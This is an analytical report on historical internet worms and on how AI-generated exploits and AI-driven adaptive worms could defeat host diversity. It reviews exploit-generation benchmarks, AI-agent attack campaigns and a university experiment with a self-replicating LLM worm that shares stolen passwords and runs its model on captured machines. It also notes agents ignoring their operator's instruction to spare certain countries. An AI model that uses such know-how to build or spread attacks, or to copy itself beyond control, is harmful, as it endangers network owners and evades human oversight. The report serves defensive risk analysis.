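The Morris worm of 1988 is named after its author, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue, noted that it could infect only two kinds of machine, Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers with versions of Berkeley Unix. It had four ways into them:

- A mail program, sendmail, had a debugging feature that let a sender run commands on the receiving machine.
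- The finger service, which gave out details about users, had a memory-corruption flaw.
- Many users had passwords that the worm could guess, from their own names or a list of 432 words.
- Machines often kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password.

The Morris worm's finger attack worked only on VAXes, because it depended on how that machine arranged the program's memory. Its other methods worked on both VAXes and Suns. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explains that the worm crossed between processors by sending the source code of a short program, which the victim machine compiled and ran. That program fetched precompiled versions of the worm for the Sun and the VAX and tried each in turn. Adding a version for a third kind of machine would have let the worm spread there too, possibly without a new exploit, since guessed passwords and trusted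 logins were not specific to either processor.

The usual figure of 6,000 hosts infected by the Morris worm comes from a television interview. Staff at MIT told reporters that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected, and journalists applied that percentage to the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT, later called the 10% "a pure guess". A Harvard researcher who asked users at other sites thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, or 2–5% of the internet, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1989). About three-quarters of hosts ran some kind of Unix, so on either estimate most Unix machines were not infected.

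Operators noticed the worm because of a mistake by Morris. Each copy was supposed to check whether its host was already infected, and sometimes to quit if it was, but the check often failed, so copies accumulated and severely slowed the machines. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes, and Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credits these patches with stopping it. GAO found that most sites were rid of it within two days.

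The response could have been faster. Many sites shut down their mail to keep the worm out, and so missed the instructions for removing it. One early warning, with correct advice, was stuck at a mail relay for about 20 hours. Nobody counted the vulnerable Suns and VAXes, so we can't tell how close the worm came to infecting them all before people stopped it.

Mirai spread across a far wider range of hardware in 2016, infecting cameras, video recorders and home routers from many manufacturers and with several families of processor. The worm searched for devices that accepted remote logins from the internet and tried about 60 combinations of factory user names and passwords. Its creators had prepared a version for each common processor, so a successful login was enough to infect a device.

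Researchers counted about 600,000 devices infected with Mirai at its peak and 200,000 to 300,000 for much of the time. Most of the devices ran some form of Linux, so they were less varied than their brands suggested. However, Mirai did not need a flaw in Linux to infect them.

Mirai had no clear end. Restarting a device removed the worm from memory, but a device that still had its factory password could be reinfected within minutes. Its creators published the source code that autumn, and other people released variants that competed for the same devices. Changing the passwords or blocking remote logins would have protected devices of every make, but switching to another make often would not have helped.

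### Worms that stopped with hosts to spare

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in a Windows file-sharing service that Microsoft had patched the month before. Later versions also spread on USB sticks and by guessing passwords for shared folders. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it infected about ten million machines, many times more than Code Red. Its operators apparently wanted money, but fear of prosecution kept them from ever using the machines for a significant attack.

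A group of companies and researchers blocked or registered the web addresses that Conficker's copies would contact for commands. This cut off the operators but did not remove the worm from infected machines, some of which stayed infected for years. Patches gradually reduced the number of machines it could still infect. Conficker had infected roughly 1% of the world's Windows machines, which numbered about a billion, so it was far from running out of them.

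The two big worms of 2017 used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April, and both worms were spreading by the end of June. WannaCry came first, in May. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that it struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and it still infected about 230,000 machines.

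The WannaCry outbreak ended after seven hours, while many machines were still vulnerable, because of a web address in the worm's code. Each copy first tried to contact that address, which nobody owned. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address and registered it, so new copies received an answer and shut down. Hutchins has since suggested, based on other flaws in the code, that the worm escaped before it was finished. NotPetya used the same exploit the following month and still infected machines.

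NotPetya entered its first networks through a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program. On each machine it collected any logins it could find in memory, then used Windows' own administration tools to log in to neighbouring machines, even fully patched ones. A company could therefore lose most of its Windows network because of one unpatched laptop or one machine with an administrator's password in memory.

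The worm searched for machines only on the networks it had entered, not across the internet. Halstead and Righetti, who estimate that it infected about 670,000 machines, judge that its creators designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. It still spread to other countries, including Russia, because multinational companies had their Ukrainian offices on the same networks as their other offices. The main limit on its spread was which networks it entered and which machines on them would accept a stolen login.

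WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted files only on Windows machines, so a company that ran some of its essential systems on Linux could have kept using those systems. Differences in patching had protected many hosts against earlier worms but offered little protection against NotPetya once it had a password.

### The eight worms compared

The shares below are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because no single count of all hosts fits every date. For Code Red, Slammer and Witty, the total is 200 million computers, the figure Geer assumed in 2005. For the later Windows worms, it is a billion Windows machines, and for Mirai, it is several billion connected devices.

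| Worm | What it needed | Hosts infected | Share of susceptible hosts | Share of all hosts | What ended or limited the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Sun 3 or VAX with Berkeley Unix | 1,000–6,000 | Unknown | 2–10% | People removed it and patched |
| Code Red (2001) | IIS web server | 359,000 | Nearly all those exposed | 0.2% | Few hosts left, then a timer |
| Slammer (2003) | SQL Server 2000 or its desktop version | 75,000 or more | Over 90% | 0.04% | No hosts left |
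| Witty (2004) | One company's firewall products | 12,000 | Nearly all those online | 0.006% | No hosts left |
| Conficker (2008) | Unpatched Windows, or a weak password | 10 million | Unknown | 1% | Patches, slowly |
| Mirai (2016) | A factory password | 600,000 | Unknown | Under 0.1% | Rival worms and a limited supply of exposed devices |
| WannaCry (2017) | Unpatched Windows | 230,000 | Unknown | 0.02% | An accidental kill switch |
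| NotPetya (2017) | Unpatched Windows, or a stolen login | 670,000 | Unknown | 0.07% | Its authors' design |

Only the Morris worm infected more than about 1% of all hosts, and the internet was then smaller than many universities' networks are today. Windows ran on over 90% of desktops for most of this period, but its market share never set the limit on how far a worm spread. No worm in the table came close to infecting 90% of any group except the exposed users of a single product.

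Code Red would have infected about half as many servers if half the owners of IIS had used another company's web server.

The table has no susceptible share for any worm after Witty, partly because most later victims were inside private networks where researchers could not count them.

### Why large worms by lone hackers became rare

Halstead and Righetti use the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and people with modest skills wrote most of them. Only four came later, and just two of those, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared after 2008. Halstead and Righetti attribute both to states.

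The list is far from complete, and leaves out Blaster, Witty and Mirai. It includes a worm only if a public source claimed that the worm did more than $800 million of damage, and such claims often can't be verified. Halstead and Righetti still think the decline is real, because independent counts confirm that many of the early worms infected very large numbers of machines.

Nine of the 13 early worms spread by email alone, so most of the decline in the list is a decline in email worms. One of them, ILOVEYOU, took an estimated two person-weeks to write and infected about 50 million computers in 2000, five times Conficker's total. Better filtering is the most likely cause of the decline, since the most direct defence against an email worm is to keep the message out of the inbox. Microsoft introduced a new spam filter in 2003 and said the following year that it caught over 90% of unwanted mail.

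Automatic updates probably did the most to stop worms that spread without human help. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly because of worms, and made automatic updates the default in Windows XP in 2004. Halstead and Righetti report that the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. If so, the unpatched share fell from 95% to 10%. Against a worm that exploits an already patched flaw (an N-day), that is about as effective as replacing one platform with nine or ten equally common ones, and it didn't require users to learn a new operating system.

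Updates help only if they are installed before the worm arrives. Xiao and colleagues say that Microsoft's managed update service now typically delivers a patch to 90% of enrolled devices in seven days. At that pace, few of those devices would still have been vulnerable to Code Red, which struck 23 days after its patch, WannaCry (59 days) or Slammer (about six months). Nearly all would have been vulnerable to a worm like Witty, which struck a day after the fix. Xiao and colleagues also found that an AI model can turn some patches into exploits within hours, which makes delays in patching riskier than they were.

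Firewalls can stop some worms even when they exploit a zero-day flaw. In August 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on its built-in firewall by default, and home routers increasingly provided similar protection. Both block unsolicited incoming connections, so a worm that scans random addresses cannot reach the flawed service. They protect much less inside an office, where computers have to accept connections from one another to share files and printers. Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all spread well in such networks.

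Safer defaults worked similarly, by removing services that owners did not know they had. The idea predates 2004. MIT's main computing project had switched off sendmail's debugging feature before the Morris worm arrived, and the worm infected none of the project's production servers.

Diversity of operating systems cannot explain the decline in hobbyists' worms. Windows still had 97% of the desktop market in 2006 and 91.5% in 2013, long after these worms had become rare. Artificial diversity is a more plausible explanation, but Windows did not randomise its memory layout until Vista, which reached consumers in 2007. Randomisation may have helped to keep such worms rare by making exploits harder to write. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. They think that WannaCry and NotPetya each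 took at least a person-year of state-level work.

Some of the decline may have been unrelated to defence. A worm that makes the news is a poor way to earn money, and Shannon and Moore warned in 2004 that attackers could exploit the same flaws far more quietly with botnets, networks of captured machines under remote control. Police had also begun to catch worm authors, which must have deterred some of those who wrote worms to show off. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

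Mirai is the best evidence that the defences mattered. Three young men in the United States, not a state or a large criminal group, wrote it and released it more than a decade after the hobbyists' worms were supposed to have ended. The devices it infected came from more manufacturers and used more kinds of processor than Windows desktops ever did. But many had no automatic updates, accepted logins from anywhere on the internet and still used their factory passwords.

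## How an adaptive attacker changes the calculation

Before AI models could write exploits, a worm meant to infect Windows laptops, Linux servers, office printers and home routers would usually have needed a different exploit for each, and hardly anyone could have paid for them all. The argument that AI removes this obstacle has four steps:

1. Host diversity caps a worm's spread because the worm needs a separate exploit for each platform.
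2. Exploits are scarce because the people who can write them are scarce.
3. AI models can now do that work cheaply.
4. The cap therefore rises from the share of hosts on a few chosen platforms towards the share of hosts with any flaw that the worm can reach.

The first step is sound, except for shared components and factory passwords. The rest of the argument depends on how much exploits cost and how many usable flaws exist.

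### What a budget buys

Suppose an attacker has a budget B, and a working exploit costs c on average, counting the money spent on attempts that fail. The attacker can afford about B/c exploits. Someone who wants as many hosts as possible will start with the largest platform and work down. If p₁ is the largest platform's share of all hosts, p₂ the next largest and so on, the susceptible share is:

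s = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ, where m is B/c rounded down

As an invented example, take ten platforms with 40%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 2%, 2% and 1% of hosts, and an attacker with $200,000:

| Cost of one exploit | Platforms covered | Susceptible share | Susceptible share if all ten were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 4 | 80% | 40% |
| $25,000 | 8 | 97% | 80% |
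| $20,000 or less | 10 | 100% | 100% |

At $100,000 per exploit, the mixture keeps 40% of hosts safe. At $20,000 it protects nobody, even if the platforms are equally common.

Cheaper exploits make the most difference to attackers with little money. A government with $1 million could already buy exploits for all ten platforms at $100,000 each. At $2,000 each, all ten cost $20,000, a fifth of the earlier price of one.

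The price of an exploit also determines which platforms are worth attacking. Suppose there are a million hosts, each worth $1 to a criminal. An exploit that costs $100,000 is profitable only on platforms with more than 100,000 hosts, which here means the three largest. If it costs $2,000, even the smallest platform, with 10,000 hosts, is worth attacking.

Low exploit prices also make it impractical to keep a worm below the epidemic threshold. For a worm with a reproduction number of 5, defenders need five equally common platforms for every exploit it carries. If exploits sell for $100,000 each, an attacker with $200,000 can buy two, and ten platforms are enough. At $2,000 each, the same budget buys 100 exploits, so defenders would need 500 platforms.

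All of this assumes that money can always buy an exploit, but a platform may have no suitable flaw, or none that anyone can find in time. Suppose each of the ten platforms independently has a 30% chance of containing a flaw that a worm could use. An attacker with unlimited money would then reach 30% of hosts on average, but would have only about a six-in-a-million chance of reaching all of them, compared with 30% in a monoculture. If the chance per platform were 90%, the attacker would reach every host in the mixed population 35% of the time. Diversity can therefore prevent a total loss even when writing exploits costs nothing, provided that usable flaws are rare.

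### Exploits prepared, updated or improvised

An attacker could prepare many exploits in advance and put them all in one worm. Like Nimda, which had five ways of spreading, this worm would have a fixed repertoire, so the table above would apply to it. The attacker could prepare the exploits with the strongest model available, since the worm would not have to carry it, and could test each one in private. But anyone who captured a copy of the worm could see every exploit and start blocking them. Exploits for published flaws would also work on fewer machines by the time the attacker had collected the others, because people keep installing patches.

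The attacker can also keep writing exploits while the worm spreads and send them to the running copies. If the worm starts with one exploit and receives another every T hours, it has 1 + t/T exploits after t hours. With a new exploit every 90 minutes, the worm in the example would cover 80% of hosts after four and a half hours and all of them after thirteen and a half. Code Red's main outbreak lasted about that long, so updates would have had time to widen its reach. Slammer's would have ended before the second exploit was ready. The attacker also needs a channel for sending updates to the copies, and defenders can cut it, as they did with Conficker.

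Criminals already have a system that produces exploits continuously, though it is not a worm. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a tool that Google's researchers call exploit_agent. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), the tool monitored popular web applications for security updates. When an update appeared, it compared the old and new code, wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it with no human involved. Google's researchers found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of evidence. A worm backed by a similar system could turn each emergency patch into a new exploit against people who had not yet installed the patch.

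An adaptive worm instead works out an attack on each host as it meets it. Its susceptible share is:

s = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Here qᵢ is the fraction of hosts on platform i that the worm finds a way into before somebody stops it. For a worm with a fixed set of exploits, qᵢ is zero on every platform they do not cover. An adaptive worm may get into some hosts on every platform, because it can guess a password on one machine and use an old flaw on the next.

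Adaptation helps a worm most where patches or diversity would otherwise have stopped it. In the accountancy firm, the fixed worm infected 24 of 40 hosts (60%). An adaptive worm that could also get into the printer, the television, one of the two servers and one of the six phones would infect 28 (70%). The gain is small because most of the firm's hosts were already susceptible. But if every laptop had installed the patch, the fixed worm would have infected nothing, while the adaptive worm could still have infected those four devices and any laptop with a guessable password.

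### What AI-made exploits cost

Exploits used to take weeks of expert work. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay from the investment firm a16z, cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which examined more than 200 zero-days and found that professionals needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of how well AI models could turn patches into exploits. Comparing a program before and after a patch shows an attacker roughly where the flaw was. The team gave six models 18 patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, along with the engine's old and new versions. The models had no internet access. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under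 an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The next best model built two.

The Windows test was harder because the models had to work from compiled programs and automatic reconstructions of the code instead of the source code. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one of the "unlikely" ones. Those ratings assume human attackers, so defenders who postpone low-rated patches may be more exposed than they realise.

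None of these 16 exploits would let a worm spread on its own. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine, so a worm could use them to do more harm after getting in, but not to reach the next host. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone. To attack a real user, an attacker would have to get that person to open a web page, and would then need further flaws to escape the browser's restrictions on web pages.

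The same caution applies to the largest set of results, described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. In October 2026, OpenAI ran a system that searched the Linux kernel for unknown flaws and produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million. Each one lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) puts the cost at $1,279 per exploit and reports that the system reproduced 1,724 flaws within 30 hours. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 such exploits from an earlier model. But all 948 require the attacker to already have an account on the machine or some other way to run programs there.

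*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of software, with 100 past flaws in 53 open-source projects. The agents received compiled copies of the vulnerable and patched programs, with no description of the flaw, and had to steal a secret file from a machine running the vulnerable version. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the flaws and stole the file in 20 cases. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and stole the file in six. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, triggered 64 but never got the file. *ExploitGym*, which gave agents an input that already triggered each flaw, found a similar gap between causing a crash and taking control. Its best model built exploits for 157 of 898 flaws.

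GPT-5.6's attempts cost $28 on average, or about $140 per success. Patches made the work easier: on 20 of the tasks, the agent succeeded five times when it could compare the program with its patched version and twice when it couldn't. In four cases it judged the flaw the patch fixed too weak to use and looked for a better one in the same program.

Standard protections made a large difference. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 exploited programs with random memory layouts and other common defences, the agent succeeded on only two. If the other 80 tasks had still failed, at the same cost per attempt, each success would have cost about $1,400. This is only a rough estimate, partly because some of the new failures came from chance or from trouble delivering the exploit. It is close to the prices for Windows and Linux:

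| Target | Approximate cost per exploit | What an attacker would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel, from patches | $2,000 | A way to run programs on the machine |
| Linux kernel, unknown flaws | $1,280 | A way to run programs on the machine |
| Open-source programs, from patches | $140 | Varies: a network connection, or someone to open a file |
| The same programs with standard protections | $1,400 | As above |

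The cost depends on how difficult the task is. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) puts the average cost of GPT-5.6 at about $147 per case, including failures, and proposes teams of open-weight agents as a cheaper substitute. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced 56 of 100 known Linux kernel flaws at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per attempt, but reproducing a flaw is only the first stage of exploiting it. For flaws in Java and JavaScript code, *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports an average of $0.97 and eight minutes.

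These prices leave out the labour of setting up the tests, and Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic's tests of its public models and the main CyberBinGym runs also had the models' safeguards switched off. Even so, if $100,000 was a fair price for an exploit before, a fall to $2,000 is far larger than the fall required to reach 100% in the table of ten platforms.

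Speed is more of a problem for a worm that builds a new exploit for every host. GPT-5.6's agent spent just over two hours on each attempt and succeeded a fifth of the time. At that rate, each copy of a worm would infect a new host about every 11 hours, and the number of infected hosts would double about every seven hours, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. An adaptive worm would spread much faster if its copies shared their exploits, or tried known flaws and weak passwords first.

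Trying again does not always help. Wijayadi and colleagues ran 20 tasks three times each, and 11.7% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the three would have succeeded on 31% of tasks, but this happened on only 25%. Some programs therefore resist repeated attacks by the same agent, and q stays below 1 for them however long the worm keeps trying.

### Flaws that a worm could use

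The susceptible share depends mainly on wormable flaws, which most published totals leave out, partly for practical reasons. Xiao and colleagues, for example, chose Windows flaws that give an ordinary user more control because a program can easily check whether such an exploit worked.

But AI has found remote flaws too. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working alone, wrote an exploit that lets an attacker on another machine run code on FreeBSD's file-sharing server. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, repeats Anthropic's account of engineers with no security training who asked the model to look for remote flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The security company Pixee reports in *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) that an AI found a remote flaw in WordPress for about $25, and that attackers were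 exploiting it 72 hours after the patch came out.

Attackers can also use flaws that were never properly announced. A maker sometimes fixes a flaw without publishing a warning, so owners don't know that the update is urgent. YesWeHack, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, gives the example of Proxmox, software for running several virtual machines on one server. In July 2023 its developers silently fixed a flaw that let people bypass the login, and attackers later rediscovered and exploited it. YesWeHack argues that AI makes it easy to search years of old code changes for such fixes. A rumour about a flaw may also be enough to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who gave his own agents only a rough idea of what a flaw was about, and they found it before the public patch.

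Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and high-risk ones from 131 to 350, according to Google figures cited by The Hacker News. Attackers who move faster than owners install patches therefore have more N-days to exploit. But disclosure also means someone has found the flaw and can fix it, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

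Well-defended software still takes more effort to exploit. The Hacker News reports in *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) that the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build an exploit for the Chrome browser. The exploit had to combine three flaws, all since fixed by Google, and took six days to build. That is fast by human standards but slow for a worm that needs a new exploit during an outbreak.

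These cases show that AI can find wormable flaws, but not how likely it is to find one on a given platform. That probability determines whether ten platforms are closer to the example with a 30% chance each or the one with 90%. Web applications and neglected network services look closer to 90% than hardened browsers do, though this is a judgement from a few cases.

### Unpopular software under attack

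AI models are trained on far more text about Windows and Linux than about a dental clinic's booking system, so they might be worse at attacking rare software. If so, diversity would still protect people who choose unusual software.

Recent cases give little support to that hope. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Forescout, a security company, used AI tools to find four flaws in OpenNDS, a program that routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show visitors a login page. Some of them let an attacker run code remotely. Wijayadi and colleagues saw no sign that the models in their tests had memorised particular flaws, which suggests the agents could work out an attack on a program without having read about its weaknesses.

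The best real-world evidence comes from an attack on PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. Its developer announced two flaws on 27 August 2026. According to the security company GreyNoise, an attacker who was probably a Russian speaker began using AI agents to exploit them four days later. The agents compared the old and new versions of the program, wrote exploits and tested them in a small laboratory network. They broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The next day, hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations.

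At one stage the attacker had a list of about 1,000 possible targets. A human expert would have had little reason to spend three weeks on an exploit for so few machines. The attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so restrictions on American models did not prevent the attack.

The attacker ran the campaign from two machines and the infected servers did not attack others, so this was not a worm. GreyNoise found that the agents took full control of the wider network at only 12 organisations, and that a web firewall stopped them in at least one case. As with Witty, the product's rarity limited the number of victims but did not protect its users. An adaptive worm could do more damage by attacking PaperCut in one office and different software in the next.

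The agents also failed to follow the attacker's instruction to avoid 28 countries. GreyNoise's figures show 20 victims in eight of those countries. A worm author therefore could not be sure that an AI model would confine an attack to one region.

Rare devices may be harder for a worm to attack than rare programs are for a human attacker with AI. The PaperCut attacker could download the software and practise on it. A worm that meets an unfamiliar factory controller has no spare copy to practise on, and a failed attempt may crash the device or alert its owner. But such equipment is often old. Goldstein quotes the AI scientist Dan Hendrycks, who points out that power plants and water systems often haven't had updates in years because operators fear setting off other failures. A worm could attack many of them through flaws that have long been public.

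### Whether exploits were the bottleneck

Cheaper exploits would change little if exploits were never scarce. Attackers have used only about 6% of published flaws, according to figures that Ezra and Zhang cite. The researcher Timothée Chauvin attributes most of the unused flaws to attackers' lack of time, which would support the argument that cheap labour leads to more attacks.

Hansen (2025), writing for the security company Root Evidence, gives a different explanation, which is that criminal groups reuse a small set of flaws because it is efficient and they do not need new methods. A gang that can already break into more firms than it can extort would gain little from another thousand exploits. A worm author who wants to infect most of a country's hosts would gain much more, because that requires a way into almost every platform.

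Attackers were also getting faster before AI agents could help them. The security firm Mandiant found that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023, and that by 2024 the average attack came a day before disclosure. Ezra and Zhang attribute this speedup mainly to governments and ransomware gangs. They think AI has let more people attack that quickly and made known flaws easier to exploit.

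They compare the present situation to 2017, when the Shadow Brokers leaked an exploit that anyone could then use. Yet WannaCry and NotPetya, the worms that used it, infected only Windows machines, because an exploit for one platform doesn't work on others.

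## Experiments with AI-driven worms on mixed hosts

In principle, an adaptive worm can spread from a Windows machine to a Linux server and then to a camera, which WannaCry and NotPetya could not do. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published an experiment that tested this. In each of 15 runs, they released a worm on an isolated network of 33 varied hosts and left it alone for a week.

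### The Toronto worm and its targets

The network belonged to a fictional company called FakeCorp. Its hosts were virtual machines that stood in for servers, workstations and smart devices, including a printer, a camera and a smart-home gateway. They ran five kinds of Linux and several versions of Windows Server.

Every host had at least one exploitable flaw, which the researchers chose from public lists of flaws and mistakes that real attackers use. On about a third of the hosts, this was a published flaw in a particular program. The others had weaknesses in how someone had set up the machine or written its software, such as a carelessly written web page, a service with no password, or a reused password. The worm started on one machine inside the network with almost no information about the others, although the researchers gave it a working login for at least one host.

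The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name to make the worm harder to copy. They gave the model no extra training but built software around it, called a harness, that divides an attack into stages, keeps notes on each target, looks up published flaws and shares stolen passwords among the worm's copies. A camera cannot run such a model, so a copy of the worm on a camera sends its prompts to a machine that can. Earlier evaluations had found models of this size too weak for serious attacks. Guan and colleagues think those evaluations underrated the models by testing them without a good harness.

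In an average run on the 33-host network, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 hosts (70%) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The longest chains of infection ran to seven generations. The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified, not by the 33 hosts.

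### Where the attempts failed

The 15 runs included 954 attempts to infect a host:

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | – | 100% |
| Correct flaw identified | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Administrator access gained | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Working copy started | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The 44% fits only the attempts in which the worm had already identified the right flaw, although Guan and colleagues describe it as a share of all attempts. A little under a third of all attempts produced a new copy. The requirement for administrator access may have lowered the total slightly, since the worm could have copied itself without that access.

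The worm infected most of the network despite this failure rate because its copies kept attacking uninfected hosts. They stopped attacking a host once they had infected it, so the failures were concentrated on the difficult hosts. Averaged by host, the success rate for gaining administrator access was 52% for published flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses.

The similarity of these two rates is probably the most important result for the argument about diversity. A conventional worm can carry an exploit for a published flaw, but it can't easily carry one for a mistake that a single company made in its own web page. The Toronto worm exploited both at similar rates, so it could use many weaknesses that a worm with fixed exploits couldn't.

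In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the worm found the flaw and chose a suitable approach, but then made an error in its code or left out a step. In another quarter, it identified the kind of flaw to look for but could not find the part of the program that contained it. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes.

### Flaws newer than the model

Three FakeCorp hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. One flaw was in Marimo, a program for writing and sharing Python code, and the worm gained full control of that host in 13 of 27 attempts. The other two flaws, Dirty Frag and Copy Fail, were in the Linux kernel. The worm succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts on the Dirty Frag host and 13 of 23 on the Copy Fail host. Altogether, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%.

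The worm did not discover these flaws. For the two kernel flaws, the researchers gave it a document with public exploit instructions, which it had to get working on the target machine. It could exploit the kernel flaws only after finding a login for the host. The worm did not look for zero-days, so the result provides no evidence about them.

The experiment shows that a worm can gain new attacks after release without anyone rewriting it. Someone would still have to send its copies information about new flaws, or the copies would have to look it up themselves. According to Guan and colleagues, attackers were using the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure, so a worm that read public warnings could find many hosts still unpatched.

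### What FakeCorp shows about diversity

Only one of FakeCorp's 33 hosts had the flaw that WannaCry used, so a worm with only that exploit would have infected about 3% of the network. A worm with a working exploit for every published flaw that opened a FakeCorp host could have entered about 11 hosts, or a third, and possibly more if it also stole passwords as NotPetya did. The adaptive worm's average of 62% is well above both figures, but these are rough estimates because nobody released the worms with fixed exploits on FakeCorp.

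Guan and colleagues also don't describe a run on a uniform network. Without one, they could not measure how much FakeCorp's variety slowed the worm or reduced its reach. If all 33 hosts had shared one flaw, the worm might have spread much faster once one copy had worked out an attack, or every copy might have stalled because the model could not exploit that flaw. A useful test would release both this worm and one with fixed exploits on a uniform network and on a mixed one.

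In one run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results, they mistakenly packed a file of FakeCorp's management passwords in with the worm. The worm's copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down every copy but one, which they missed, and that copy used the same passwords to spread through the network again. The hosts' operating systems were as varied as before, but the passwords in effect turned the network into a monoculture. The faster spread suggests that having to work out a separate attack for each host slows an adaptive worm, though this was a single, unplanned run.

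FakeCorp's operating systems were also less diverse than its flaws. At least 25 of the 33 hosts ran Linux. If all kinds of Linux count as one platform and all versions of Windows as another, the effective number of platforms was at most 1.6. The simulated smart devices ran ordinary operating systems, so the worm was never tested on the unusual software inside a real camera or printer.

The worm succeeded 72% of the time at privilege escalation (turning ordinary access to a machine into administrator access) and 63% of the time against flaws in network services. Its success rates were between 34% and 49% for web flaws, privilege escalation on Windows, and attacks that needed a password. Guan and colleagues suggest that Windows was harder because the model's training included more examples of attacks on Linux, and because Windows is harder to administer through typed commands. When attacking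 web pages, the model often generated addresses that did not exist.

Unfamiliar software may therefore still give some protection, since an adaptive worm can get into a larger fraction of hosts on some platforms than on others. The evidence is weak, because the categories combine the platform with the type of flaw and few of the hosts ran Windows. Windows is also widely used, and a later model with more training on it might do as well there as on Linux.

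### An easy network and a slow worm

The 62% figure applies only to a network where every host has a usable flaw. If a fifth of a company's hosts had such a flaw and the worm succeeded against them at the same rate, it would infect about 12% of all the company's hosts. It would also spend time attacking well-protected machines, which might attract attention. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak hosts among many strong ones.

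FakeCorp had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and nobody watching for intruders. Its network was flat, meaning every host could reach every other. In their published FAQ, Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic barriers between parts of the network would greatly limit the worm's reach.

Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected hosts grew roughly in a straight line at first, although the simplest epidemic models predict that each new copy speeds up the spread. One likely reason is that the copies shared a fixed supply of computing power. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs at the same time, so each run could make only about ten simultaneous requests to the model, however many copies of the worm it had.

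Because of the shared pool, the main runs also did not test part of the central claim. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because it runs its model on the machines it captures. In these runs, however, requests from every copy travelled back through earlier copies to the first attacking machine, and from there to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would have cut off the whole worm from its model.

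The researchers tested the missing step separately on hosts with their own GPUs, starting the worm with administrator logins. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), the worm set up the model and started a copy of itself that used it. When the copy could rely on the shared pool instead, the worm succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. The experiments show that the worm can do each step, but not that it could have spread through FakeCorp using only captured hardware.

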